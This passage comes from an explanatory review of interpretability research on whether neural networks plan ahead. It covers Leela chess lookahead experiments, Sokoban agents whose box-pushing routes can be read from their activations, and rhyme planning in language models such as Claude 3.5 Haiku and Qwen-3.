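The puzzle filter also favored puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. Almost all the effects are weaker in the remaining 17% of selected puzzles. For L12H12, the result reverses in that group, and the single connection matters less than the other 4,095 together. The averages therefore describe sacrifices better than they describe difficult positions in general.

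### Five and seven moves ahead

Cruz based his study on this dependence on squares. He labelled each puzzle by the squares where successive moves land, using a new digit for each new square. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle, since the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. In a 122 puzzle, the player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

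Among three-move puzzles, patching the third move's square had the largest effect in the 112 group, followed by 123 and then 122. L12H12 was the most important head for 112 puzzles, while no single head mattered much for the other two groups.

The fifth move followed a similar rule, with the last three digits predicting how strong an effect its square had. The effect was strong in 11223 puzzles, where those digits have the form of a sacrifice followed by a blow elsewhere. It was moderate in 11234 puzzles, where the last three squares all differ, and almost absent in 11233 puzzles, where the player captures the piece that has just moved. L12H12 also carried information straight from the fifth move's square to the first's in 11223 puzzles. Cruz concludes that the network applies much the same mechanism at different distances. The rule has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles L12H12 mainly carried information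 from the third move, where he expected the fifth, and in 12344 puzzles it seemed to do something entirely different.

Head L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active when it doesn't.

The evidence for lookahead to the seventh move, the player's fourth, is thin. Cruz had to relax the selection rules to collect about 2,200 seven-move puzzles. In the group he examined most closely, where only the first two moves share a square, a probe for the seventh move's square had low accuracy, slightly better than on a random network. Patching that square had a small effect. Cruz says the seventh move is probably near the limit of Leela's lookahead. The abstract's statement that the network can process board states "up to seven moves ahead" is true only in this weak sense.

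Probes found the squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no significant effect in any group of puzzles where they differed from the squares of the player's moves. Jenner and colleagues had noticed the same thing. They suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's move any worse. The second explanation makes sense when the reply only limits the damage, but it works less well for a sacrifice, where the reply makes the player's next move possible. In the sacrifice puzzles, however, the reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, so patching can't separate their effects.

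### Two lines at once

To find out whether Leela compares lines of play, Cruz selected puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves at least 30% probability and predicted with confidence how play would continue after either one. The target squares of both first moves and both third moves had to be different. Out of about four million puzzles, 609 qualified.

Patching the square of the third move in either of the two lines often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other. This is what one would expect if each line's follow-up counted in favour of its first move.

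This result is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so if damage to line B lowers the probability of its first move, the probabilities of the other moves rise automatically. The result would look the same if Leela assessed each line separately and compared them only when scaling the probabilities to add up to 100%. Cruz found that L12H12 handled the two lines largely independently. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each of the four groups he plotted.

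A newer Leela network, called BT4, shows a similar separation. Lin and colleagues broke its activations into sparse features and found the 100 that most influenced each of its two most likely moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7.05% of their combined features, though this was well above the 0.17% expected for random sets. In positions where the network strongly favoured one move, the overlap was 1.63%. In those positions, suppressing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but those for the rival move by only 1.8%.

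Leela probably looks ahead along more than one line, which is search in the broad sense. This falls well short of minimax, which also compares the opponent's possible replies to each move. Nearly all the puzzles in these studies have one obvious reply, so they can't show whether Leela ever makes this comparison.

### Forgotten puzzles

Cruz built a simple position by hand with two ways to force mate in two. Leela chose neither, although L12H12 still attended weakly to the relevant squares. Sandmann and colleagues found that such failures are common and that the network often has the right move earlier in the same forward pass.

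A method called the logit lens shows what the network would play if it stopped after a given layer. It sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and sends the result to the policy output. For Leela, this gives a full set of move probabilities after each layer. When these early versions play as separate engines, they get stronger with depth, but not steadily. In a tournament among them, the rating rose from 351 for the input stage to 993 by layer 5. It reached only 1,082 by layer 10, then climbed quickly to 2,268 for the full network.

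In one puzzle that Leela solves, the early layers favour captures. The winning knight sacrifice first becomes the most likely move at layer 6, with a probability of 27%. At layer 9 the most likely move is a queen check that loses the queen (49%), and at layer 12 it is a quiet rook move (52%). The sacrifice then becomes the most likely move again and reaches 88% in the final output. The wrong moves along the way resemble a series of rules of thumb, each slightly more sophisticated than the last.

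In other puzzles, some intermediate layer ranks the winning move first but the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also checked that Leela would find the rest of the solution if someone played the correct moves for it up to that point. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela replaces the winning move with a quiet one. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

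An intermediate layer might rank the right move first by luck, for example because it favours captures and the winning move happens to be a capture. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

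The researchers also cut the connection in attention head L12H12 from the third move's square to the first's, using 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected lookahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the winning move first. The cut removed that move from first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, while cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together did so in 9.8%. When they also cut the matching connection in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%, against 7.5% for a comparable control. The 29.9% and 44.4% figures are minimum estimates of how often the ranking depends on this information, since the information can take other routes. The results don't show how much of the intermediate layers' remaining success comes from simple preferences.

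The value head's outputs support the idea that Leela has the knowledge it needs. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move Leela chooses. In the original position, its average estimate is 21.6% for a win and 36.3% for a loss. After the winning move, its estimate of a win rises to 75.6%. But comparing moves this way requires playing each one on the board and running the network again, which a program that plays directly from the policy output doesn't do before choosing a move.

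To test whether the training objective could explain the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on each one. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the winning move, so the network would have learned to play the solution if these positions had appeared in training.

They suspect a learned preference for safe play. In ordinary games it is sensible to protect the king and deal with the opponent's threats before giving up pieces, and a puzzle that calls for a sacrifice is an exception. To measure such preferences, they borrowed formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score things like king safety. If c is one of these scores and p(m) is the probability of move m, the network's preference for the concept is

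Σ p(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

The measure is the average change in the score when moves are drawn from the network's probabilities. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and the late layers shifted towards safer ones. In 63.4% of the puzzles where the network ranked the winning move first and later dropped it, that move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the reversal often happens in the last stage of calculation.

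Finally, they steered the activations at layer 13 in a direction that made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They found this direction using positions from ordinary games. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Across a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had solved. Random directions helped much less.

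This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. It is less clear that steering only uncovers solutions the network has already computed, because with the same change, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward attacking play, so pushing Leela towards attack would improve its score even where its lookahead had found nothing.

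Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in all the other Leela networks they examined. Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in BT4, where a queen capture gave immediate checkmate but the network preferred a pawn capture by 35.8% to 28.8%. When they removed one of White's own pawns that was irrelevant to the mate, the probability of the queen capture rose to 91.7%. Suppressing the feature that detected this pawn had almost the same effect. They traced the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence, though they did so for a single position. For Go, Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Haoxing Du that applied the logit lens to the superhuman network Leela Zero, but it measured only how much the intermediate outputs differed from the final one.

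### Calculation or stored patterns

Leela may have learned from many similar games that a knight sacrifice like the one on g6 works when a rook can reach a certain square and the enemy king has no escape. That pattern would include h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it. A probe could learn that the third move tends to land on squares of this kind. None of this would require the network to represent the position after the pawn captures the knight. Cruz says his results can't settle whether Leela is truly planning or matching patterns in a sophisticated way.

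The choice of puzzles rules out only crude versions of this idea. If a network with 390,000 parameters can't solve a position, a very simple rule probably can't either. But Leela is more than 200 times as large and has room for many patterns that the small network lacks. Selecting puzzles that the small network fails to solve will favour those that require rare patterns as well as those that require long calculations.

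The strong dependence on square patterns is also evidence for stored patterns. A general procedure for playing moves forward should work about equally well wherever the opponent's reply lands. Leela instead seems to respond best to a sacrifice followed by a strong move elsewhere, especially one that leads to mate. Still, L12H12 responds to much the same pattern whether it starts at the first move or the third. That is hard to explain if the network has memorised each combination as a whole, and looks more like a reusable step that can apply at different points in a line.

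The experiment with the piece-movement heads is the hardest for the sceptic to explain. In the example, no rook stands on h4 yet, but in puzzles of this kind Leela's decision often depends on information flowing out of the future square along the lines that the arriving piece would control. Heads for other pieces don't have this effect. Even a pattern detector that works out what a rook would attack from h4 would be representing a consequence of a future move. If that representation helps determine the present move, it meets the definition of lookahead, however the network learned it.

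The dispute is then more about how general Leela's lookahead is than about whether it looks ahead. At one extreme, Leela could update an internal board move by move, which would work in any legal position. At the other, it could have a few hundred specialised routines, each representing a future move in one kind of tactic. The first extreme is doubtful because an internal board would have to include the opponent's reply, and the opponent's squares had no separate effect.

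If Leela calculated one ply after another, longer combinations might need later layers. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, offers some indirect evidence from another network. Maia-3 imitates human players and takes a rating as part of its input, so the same network can play like a beginner or an expert. Litman switched off each attention head in turn and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. He then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

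depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved towards later layers for every type of move he tried, even blunders. The size of the shift varied with the type of tactic but not with the length of the combination. For a knight fork of king and queen, the average moved 0.51 layers more than for the best alternative move in the same position. For mates in one, two and three, the extra shifts were 0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers, and the differences between them were within the margin of error.

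Litman's result is more consistent with a network that recognises tactics than with one that calculates ply by ply. But it measures how far the important heads move when the rating changes, so it doesn't establish that a mate in three uses the same layers as a mate in one. A network could also work on several future moves in parallel. In Lin and colleagues' tests, BT4's accuracy fell from 99.6% on mates in one to 70.7% on mates in five. That drop fits both kinds of network, because longer mates take more calculation and each particular long pattern is rarer in the training games.

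Unfamiliar positions should be a better test, because stored patterns are less likely to apply. Chess960 uses the normal rules but shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the largest network trained by Ruoss and colleagues drops from a rating of 2750 in standard chess to near amateur level in Chess960. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes training a similar network and testing it on four kinds of unfamiliar board. Its conclusion is more favourable: such networks can combine what they have learned in new ways.

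The drop in Chess960 suggests that a searchless network relies heavily on familiar positions. The network might stop representing future moves correctly, or it might represent them as before and misjudge where they lead, but the drop doesn't show which. Cruz proposes studying Leela's lookahead in positions unlike its training data and in chess with slightly altered rules. If patching the third move's square and blocking the piece-movement heads had the same effects there, those effects would be much harder to attribute to memorised tactics.

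## Plans inside agents that solve box-pushing puzzles

In the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers can read a network's entire plan and follow its growth. They also understand much of the mechanism that builds the plan, including why it gets longer when the network has more time. In chess, researchers found traces of single future moves, which were faint by the seventh move ahead.

### Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and has to push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Pushing a box onto the nearest target can also be a mistake, because it may block the only passage to another box, and the player may not discover this until much later. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete,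 meaning that large levels can be as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

Most of the experiments use levels of 10 by 10 squares with walls around the edge, which leaves an 8 by 8 playing area for four boxes and four targets. The levels come in three grades of difficulty, with the medium and hard grades made up of levels that successively stronger networks failed to solve in ten attempts.

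### A network that repeats its computation

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan without any planning machinery in its design. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), holds activations for every square of the board and carries them over from one move to the next. Each layer updates a square using the activations of that square and its eight neighbours, and a rough summary of the whole board. The version that later researchers studied has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run through the three layers is called a "tick".

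The network was trained by reinforcement learning. It earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and it lost a fraction of a point for every step. Training made the network more likely to repeat choices that had led to higher scores. Researchers call this kind of training model-free because it gives the network no simulator for trying out moves and no search procedure.

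Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They expected a planner to handle unfamiliar levels, learn from fairly little data and benefit from extra time. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels at the easiest difficulty, while I2A, a network designed to simulate future moves, solved 84%. The DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

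To test whether extra time helps, researchers blocked the agent's first moves, so that the network processed the same board for up to ten extra steps. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A fixed rule for choosing moves would gain nothing from processing the same board again, but this result doesn't show what the network does with the extra time.

### Reading the plan

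Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC of the same size and looked for a plan in its activations. They guessed that the network would represent its plan square by square, so they probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The board shows neither fact, so the researchers let the agent finish each level and then worked out the answers for every earlier moment.

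The smallest probe is linear and uses only one layer's 32 activations for the square in question. In the second layer, its F1 scores across the four directions were 0.91 to 0.93 for box pushes and 0.82 to 0.83 for the agent's own steps. A baseline probe that predicted box pushes from only the visible contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

That baseline is very weak, because one can infer almost nothing about a route from the contents of one square. When both probes could also use the eight surrounding squares, the baseline rose to between 0.40 and 0.42, and the probe on the network's activations reached 0.93 to 0.94. The network has clearly computed something that a linear probe can't get from the nearby board. The comparison doesn't show how well a short route-finding program would do.

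Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of actions, such as left, left, up, right. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the action at each of the next ten steps, but these did only slightly better than probes trained on the visible board. The network seems to store its plan as directions tied to squares on the board rather than as an ordered list of moves.

Together, the arrows for box pushes form routes that connect boxes to targets. Some chains of arrows start next to a box and extend forward, while others start at a target and extend backward until the two chains meet. Several routes can grow during the same tick. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the way to another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, two routes led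 to the same target until one switched to a different target.

When the researchers added a wall across a route in the middle of a level, the arrows formed a detour. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the old route sometimes stayed. Routes even formed on boards with no agent. The researchers built these levels by hand to make the patterns easy to see, so the examples don't show how often each pattern occurs.

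### Inserting a different plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows the decoded plan by building levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They tried to steer it onto the long one by adding the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at the squares of the short route, and its direction for an arrow at the first square of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

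In 200 levels where the agent chose its own path, the success rate was 90% to 99%, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random directions of similar size. In another 200 levels, where the agent chose a box's route, the success rates in the three layers were 56%, 73% and 81%, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random directions. Random directions succeeded surprisingly often in some layers, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it.

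In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on hard levels. When they changed the predicted direction for a box, the agent pushed it in the new direction 49.3% of the time. Many failures involved pushes that would have left the box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%.

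These interventions show that the arrows affect behaviour, but they give less evidence of how far ahead an arrow can be and still influence the agent's next move. The researchers changed either the arrow for the next push or the arrows on many squares of a route at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of a single distant arrow.

### More time, longer plans

A set of corridor levels directly links the length of the plan to computing time. Each level has a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and a second target at the entrance with another box next to it. The agent starts beside this second box. It has to push the box out of the way, because the obvious first move, pushing it onto the near target, seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable.

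Bush and colleagues made 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths and varied how many steps the agent had to wait before moving. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps for corridors of 2 squares, one for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. Each extra step therefore let it handle about four more squares of corridor. Longer corridors require more waiting because, as the probes show, a chain of arrows grows backward from the far end, and the plan for the near box changes once the chain reaches the entrance.

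A local rule against blocking corridors would solve these levels without any lookahead, but it would work equally fast at every length. In a similar set of levels, none of which the agent could solve without waiting, the researchers inserted an arrow for stepping into the corridor. Inserting it in the second layer often made the agent push the box aside and solve the level. The inserted arrow is only a few moves away, but it replaces a chain that would otherwise have had to grow from the far end.

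The same effect appears in ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving the agent six extra steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, and that the rate declined slightly beyond sixteen. The decoded plan became longer and more accurate while the agent waited. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

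### Walking in circles

Even when no one blocks its moves, the agent often gets extra time by walking in a loop that returns to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 such loops in medium levels. Each step carries a 0.1-point penalty, but solving a level earns 10 points, so training can favor a short delay if it prevents a mistake that the agent can't undo.

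Most loops begin in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete. At the start of a loop, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at similar times in other levels. The score improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 outside them.

The researchers also made the agent wait for six steps at the start, and about 75% of the early loops disappeared. When they replaced a loop with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. Finally, they trained new networks that could wait for a smaller penalty than moving. Waiting replaced many of the looping steps, while the combined number of waiting and looping steps stayed roughly constant.

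Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the agent's loops deliberate. They have strong evidence that training favoured loops because they give the network more time to compute, but weaker evidence that the network represents that it is stalling. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop had an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes.

### How the network stores and extends a route

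*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, showed that the plan can be read without a probe. The network's three layers together hold 96 activations for each square of the board. A channel is the picture of the board formed by taking the same activation on every square. In one channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means the agent will push a box to the right from there. Of the 96 channels, 59 contain parts of routes.

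To test this reading, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 route channels cut the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to the number of channels erased. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements also redirected it in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 20.7% using the earlier probe. The researchers conclude that the probe had partly relied on channels that correlate with the plan but don't drive it.

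The network builds a route in small steps. It first activates squares next to boxes, targets and the agent. Small tables of weights, called kernels, then pass the activation from each square to the next. For a channel that stands for pushes to the right, a simplified version of the update is

new r(x) = a · r(x − 1) + b · r(x + 1) + s(x)

where r(x) is the activation on square x, and s(x) is the signal from whatever stands there. The term with a extends a route forward from a box, and the term with b extends one backward from a target. Other kernels let a route turn by passing activation to a channel for a different direction. They are weaker, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.

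Walls contribute negative values to s(x), which stop a route from running through them. The same kernels then carry the negative values back along the route and erase it, so another route can form. When the researchers made the values at certain wall squares positive, the route in one level went through the wall. In a sample drawn from 512 levels, the same change prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and 48.9% for channels that hold imminent ones.

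If two routes lead away from the same box, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest remains active. When the researchers cut the connections between two of these channels, both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of channel and kernel in four more DRC networks they had trained from different random starting weights.

This competition bears on whether the network searches. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not, because they found no sign that it assigned a value to each complete plan. The circuit found later does compare possible routes, so it counts as search in the broad sense of comparing several futures. But it compares them by the strength of an activation, which doesn't measure how good a route is.

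Taufeeque and colleagues planted two unfinished routes in the network's activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. This shows that the network normally chooses short routes because it completes them sooner, even though the training reward penalised every step.

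The account doesn't yet explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why slightly moving an irrelevant obstacle can change the whole plan.

### Counting the steps

In the 2024 study, a probe on hard levels identified at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. This is much further ahead than anything in the chess experiments, but the distances aren't directly comparable. The 50 steps include all the walking between pushes, and the push may be the first one on a very short route. If a box is next to its target, an observer could guess the direction of the push from the board, whether it will happen in 3 steps or in 50. Measuring how far ahead the network's plans can be decoded would require a baseline at each distance.

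The map of arrows also contains little information about timing. Its channels distinguish roughly between the next 10 steps and the period from 10 to 50 steps ahead. This distinction matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, then moves to a short-term channel. For many purposes, the length of a connected route in squares is therefore a better measure of the plan than the number of steps until a push. Neither measure can extend past the end of the level. The median solution in the easiest grade takes 30 steps, so plans in those levels often cannot reach 50 steps ahead.

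With the same weights, the agent could handle a corridor of 2 squares immediately and one of 14 squares after three extra computing steps. A lookahead depth for this network therefore means little without the amount of computing time the network had.

A network can also form a long plan without repetition. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a network with many layers but no memory between moves, and a probe identified about 80% of its box pushes 50 steps ahead. The ResNet computes its plan from scratch before every move, and the plan doesn't improve as the level goes on. How far ahead it plans depends on what it can compute in one forward pass, whereas the DRC can keep extending its plan across moves.

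### Larger levels

The last stage of the DRC, which turns activations into a move, only works on 10-by-10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a much smaller one that works at any size and left the rest of the network unchanged. On a collection of levels made for human players, this version solved 221 of the 486 levels no larger than the training boards, and 64 of the 484 that exceeded ten squares in both directions. The agent needed 128 steps of waiting to solve one of the large levels. It solved another with up to 16 steps of waiting but failed with 32 or more.

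More time doesn't always help. On a series of boards with winding lanes, the agent solved every size up to 15 by 15 but none larger, however long it waited. This is probably because, as Taufeeque and colleagues later found, the activations on large boards fade as a route gets longer, and the plan can't extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares.

For example, if each square passed on 80% of the activation it received, only about 4% would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 80% to 96%, and 54% would remain. The real network is more complicated, but Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update its activations by 1.2. Without further training, the network then solved the winding levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of another level that it had previously solved only at 20 by 20.

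A factor of 1.4, which the paper's main text recommends, was too high in at least the 40-by-40 level shown in the appendix. In the simplified calculation, each square would pass on 112% of what it received, so errors would grow instead of fading. In the actual network, the plan got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere on the board changed erratically from step to step.

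## Planning a rhyme: evidence from language models

The Sokoban agent stores its plan as arrows on a map of the board, so researchers knew where to look for it. A language model has no board, but when it writes a rhyming couplet, the first line sets the sound the second must end on, several words before the model gets there. Researchers therefore know what kind of word to look for and roughly when it will come. Their conclusions range from planning in every model tested to very little planning at all, sometimes for the same model.

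### The carrot and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected to find that it improvised, writing six sensible words and only then picking a seventh that fitted and rhymed.

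Researchers traced the choice of "rabbit" back through a feature circuit, using a set of 30 million sparse features. Much of the circuit ran through the line break, which is a separate token before the second line. Features active on the word "it" activated features for endings that sound like "it" or "eet". At the line break, these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later promoted that word at the end of the second line. The model had two candidate words available before it had written any of the second line.

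To test whether the model used the features for "rabbit" and "habit", the researchers suppressed them and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They intervened at one token at a time, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

The candidates also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted features that respond just before comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The two versions first differ at the fourth word, so the planned word influenced a choice three words before its own place in the line.

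The researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", changing the line from the first word. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the injection overrode the rhyme scheme rather than selecting a rhyming word. One published example for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", which suggests the injected feature represents some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

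The 70% measures how often an inserted plan controls the line, not how often the model makes a plan by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned in the others or their features had missed the plan. They present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and say their circuits gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outsiders can't repeat the work, because Anthropic has published neither the model nor the features. The later studies use open models, whose weights anyone can download.

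### Redirecting the rhyme

Maar and colleagues wanted a test simple enough to run on many models. They chose ten families of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight", and had another model write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per family to compute steering vectors from one family to another. They then had the model under test continue from each of the remaining 20 lines 50 times. During these runs they multiplied the steering vector by 1.5 and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break.

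The researchers tested this steering on 20 pairs of rhyme families in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. All but two of the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one, and those two rhymed poorly to begin with. These results come from the layer and position where steering worked best for each model and pair.

Hanna and Ameisen got a similar result with sparse features in Qwen-3 models. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics. At the end of each line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is a moderate success, since even the largest model they studied this way normally rhymed only about 60% of the time.

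In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui used activation patching to change the rhymes that language models chose. One couplet began with the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright". When they replaced the activations at "fright" with those from the same line ending in "fear", a model finished the couplet with "and hoped that someone would appear". Patching every layer at the first line's last word redirected the rhyme in 75% of attempts in Llama-3.1-70B, 76% in Qwen3-32B and 85% in Gemma-3-27B.

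All these experiments show that activations at the end of the first line control a word that comes much later, but this doesn't establish that the model plans that word in advance. A model could write the second line without using any information about rhyme until it reaches the last word, and only then use the activations from the first line. If the activations at "fright" were changed to carry the sound of "fear", this model would rhyme with "fear" too. The altered representation may concern a word already in the text, whereas lookahead requires a representation of a word still to come. To distinguish between the two, researchers have to examine what happens between the first line and the rhyme.

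### The words before the rhyme

Maar and colleagues took couplets whose second line a model had written, deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. One second line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick", written to rhyme with "brick". Without the first line, the model has no sign that it needs a rhyme. If it still tends to fill in "trick" or another word that rhymes with "brick", the earlier words of the line must make such words more likely.

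In all 23 models, this happened more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often words from the other rhyme families appeared. The couplet's topic could explain part of the effect. A first line about the night sky might lead to stars in the second line, and stars suggest "light" regardless of the rhyme. Steering partly controls for this because it changes the rhyme but not the first line. After steering, the missing word still came from the new family about as often as it normally came from the original one. For example, after a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" makes "light" a likely next word.

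Hanna and Ameisen ran a different test on Qwen-3 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept the first line fixed and steered the model towards a new rhyme throughout, but took the unfinished second line either from the model's normal output or from a steered run. If steering had made the model prepare for the new rhyme, the words written under steering should have made that rhyme easier to reach. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often with either version.

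The researchers also stopped steering and gave the model the line it had written under steering. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with almost every time when given its own original line. They had included only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully, which inflates the rate for the original lines, so the gap might not mean that the original words were better preparation for the rhyme. They conclude that Qwen-3 plans forward in couplets but shows no strong backward planning, since the words before the rhyme don't clearly lead up to it.

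Maar and colleagues tested Qwen3 models too, including the one with 14 billion parameters, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. In the test that deletes the first line, only the words of the second line can favour a rhyme, so even a slight effect is visible. When the first line is present, the model can look up the rhyme directly and may produce it whatever the earlier words of the second line are. Those words could therefore make the rhyme more likely even if the model doesn't need them to produce it. Hanna and Ameisen found that steering changed the intermediate words in their two largest models, and changed them earlier in the line than random variation did, but they doubt that the new words were preparation for the new rhyme.

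The two groups describe quite similar mechanisms. In the larger Qwen-3 models, there is little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. A few words before the end, features that activate as a line of verse nears its end cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme features. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted these end-of-line features early, the model rhymed more than two words too soon and sometimes kept on rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time, in couplets that they had previously always rhymed.

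In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but mostly affect the output near the end of the second line. They copied the outputs of these heads from a steered run into a normal one at a point where the two versions of the line diverged. In the four couplets they examined, this reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. So the rhyme influences words before the last one in this model, though usually only those shortly before it.

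Qwen-3 may also contain something closer to a plan for a particular word. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found a feature for the rhyming word that was active before the word appeared, such as one for "night" just before the phrase "in the night". They then activated such features while the models continued children's stories. In a story about a girl on a walk, the continuation changed from "saw a cat and started to follow it" to "saw a cat in the night". But even the largest model used the word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to fit it in only about 10% of outputs.

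### Last word or line break

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the plan for the rhyme appeared at the line break. Ma and Rui tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, to see whether they also plan at that position.

The study's first experiment used 1,200 couplets to train linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at the line break, on average eight tokens earlier. These probes did much better than the study's probes on ordinary text, which at that distance did no better than guessing from word frequency. A word that far ahead therefore cannot generally be read from the models' activations.

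The control doesn't show that the model represents a plan at the line break. The last word of the first line, just before the break, determines the rhyme. If the model copies that word's sound to the line break, a probe can learn which words usually complete the rhyme. Ma and Rui point out that attention might produce such a copy without any later part of the model using it.

In Gemma-3, probes at the line break were more accurate than probes on the first word of the second line, by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest. In the other two families, only the largest models showed a clear gap. The information the probes detect is therefore concentrated at the end of the first line and becomes easier to read there as models grow.

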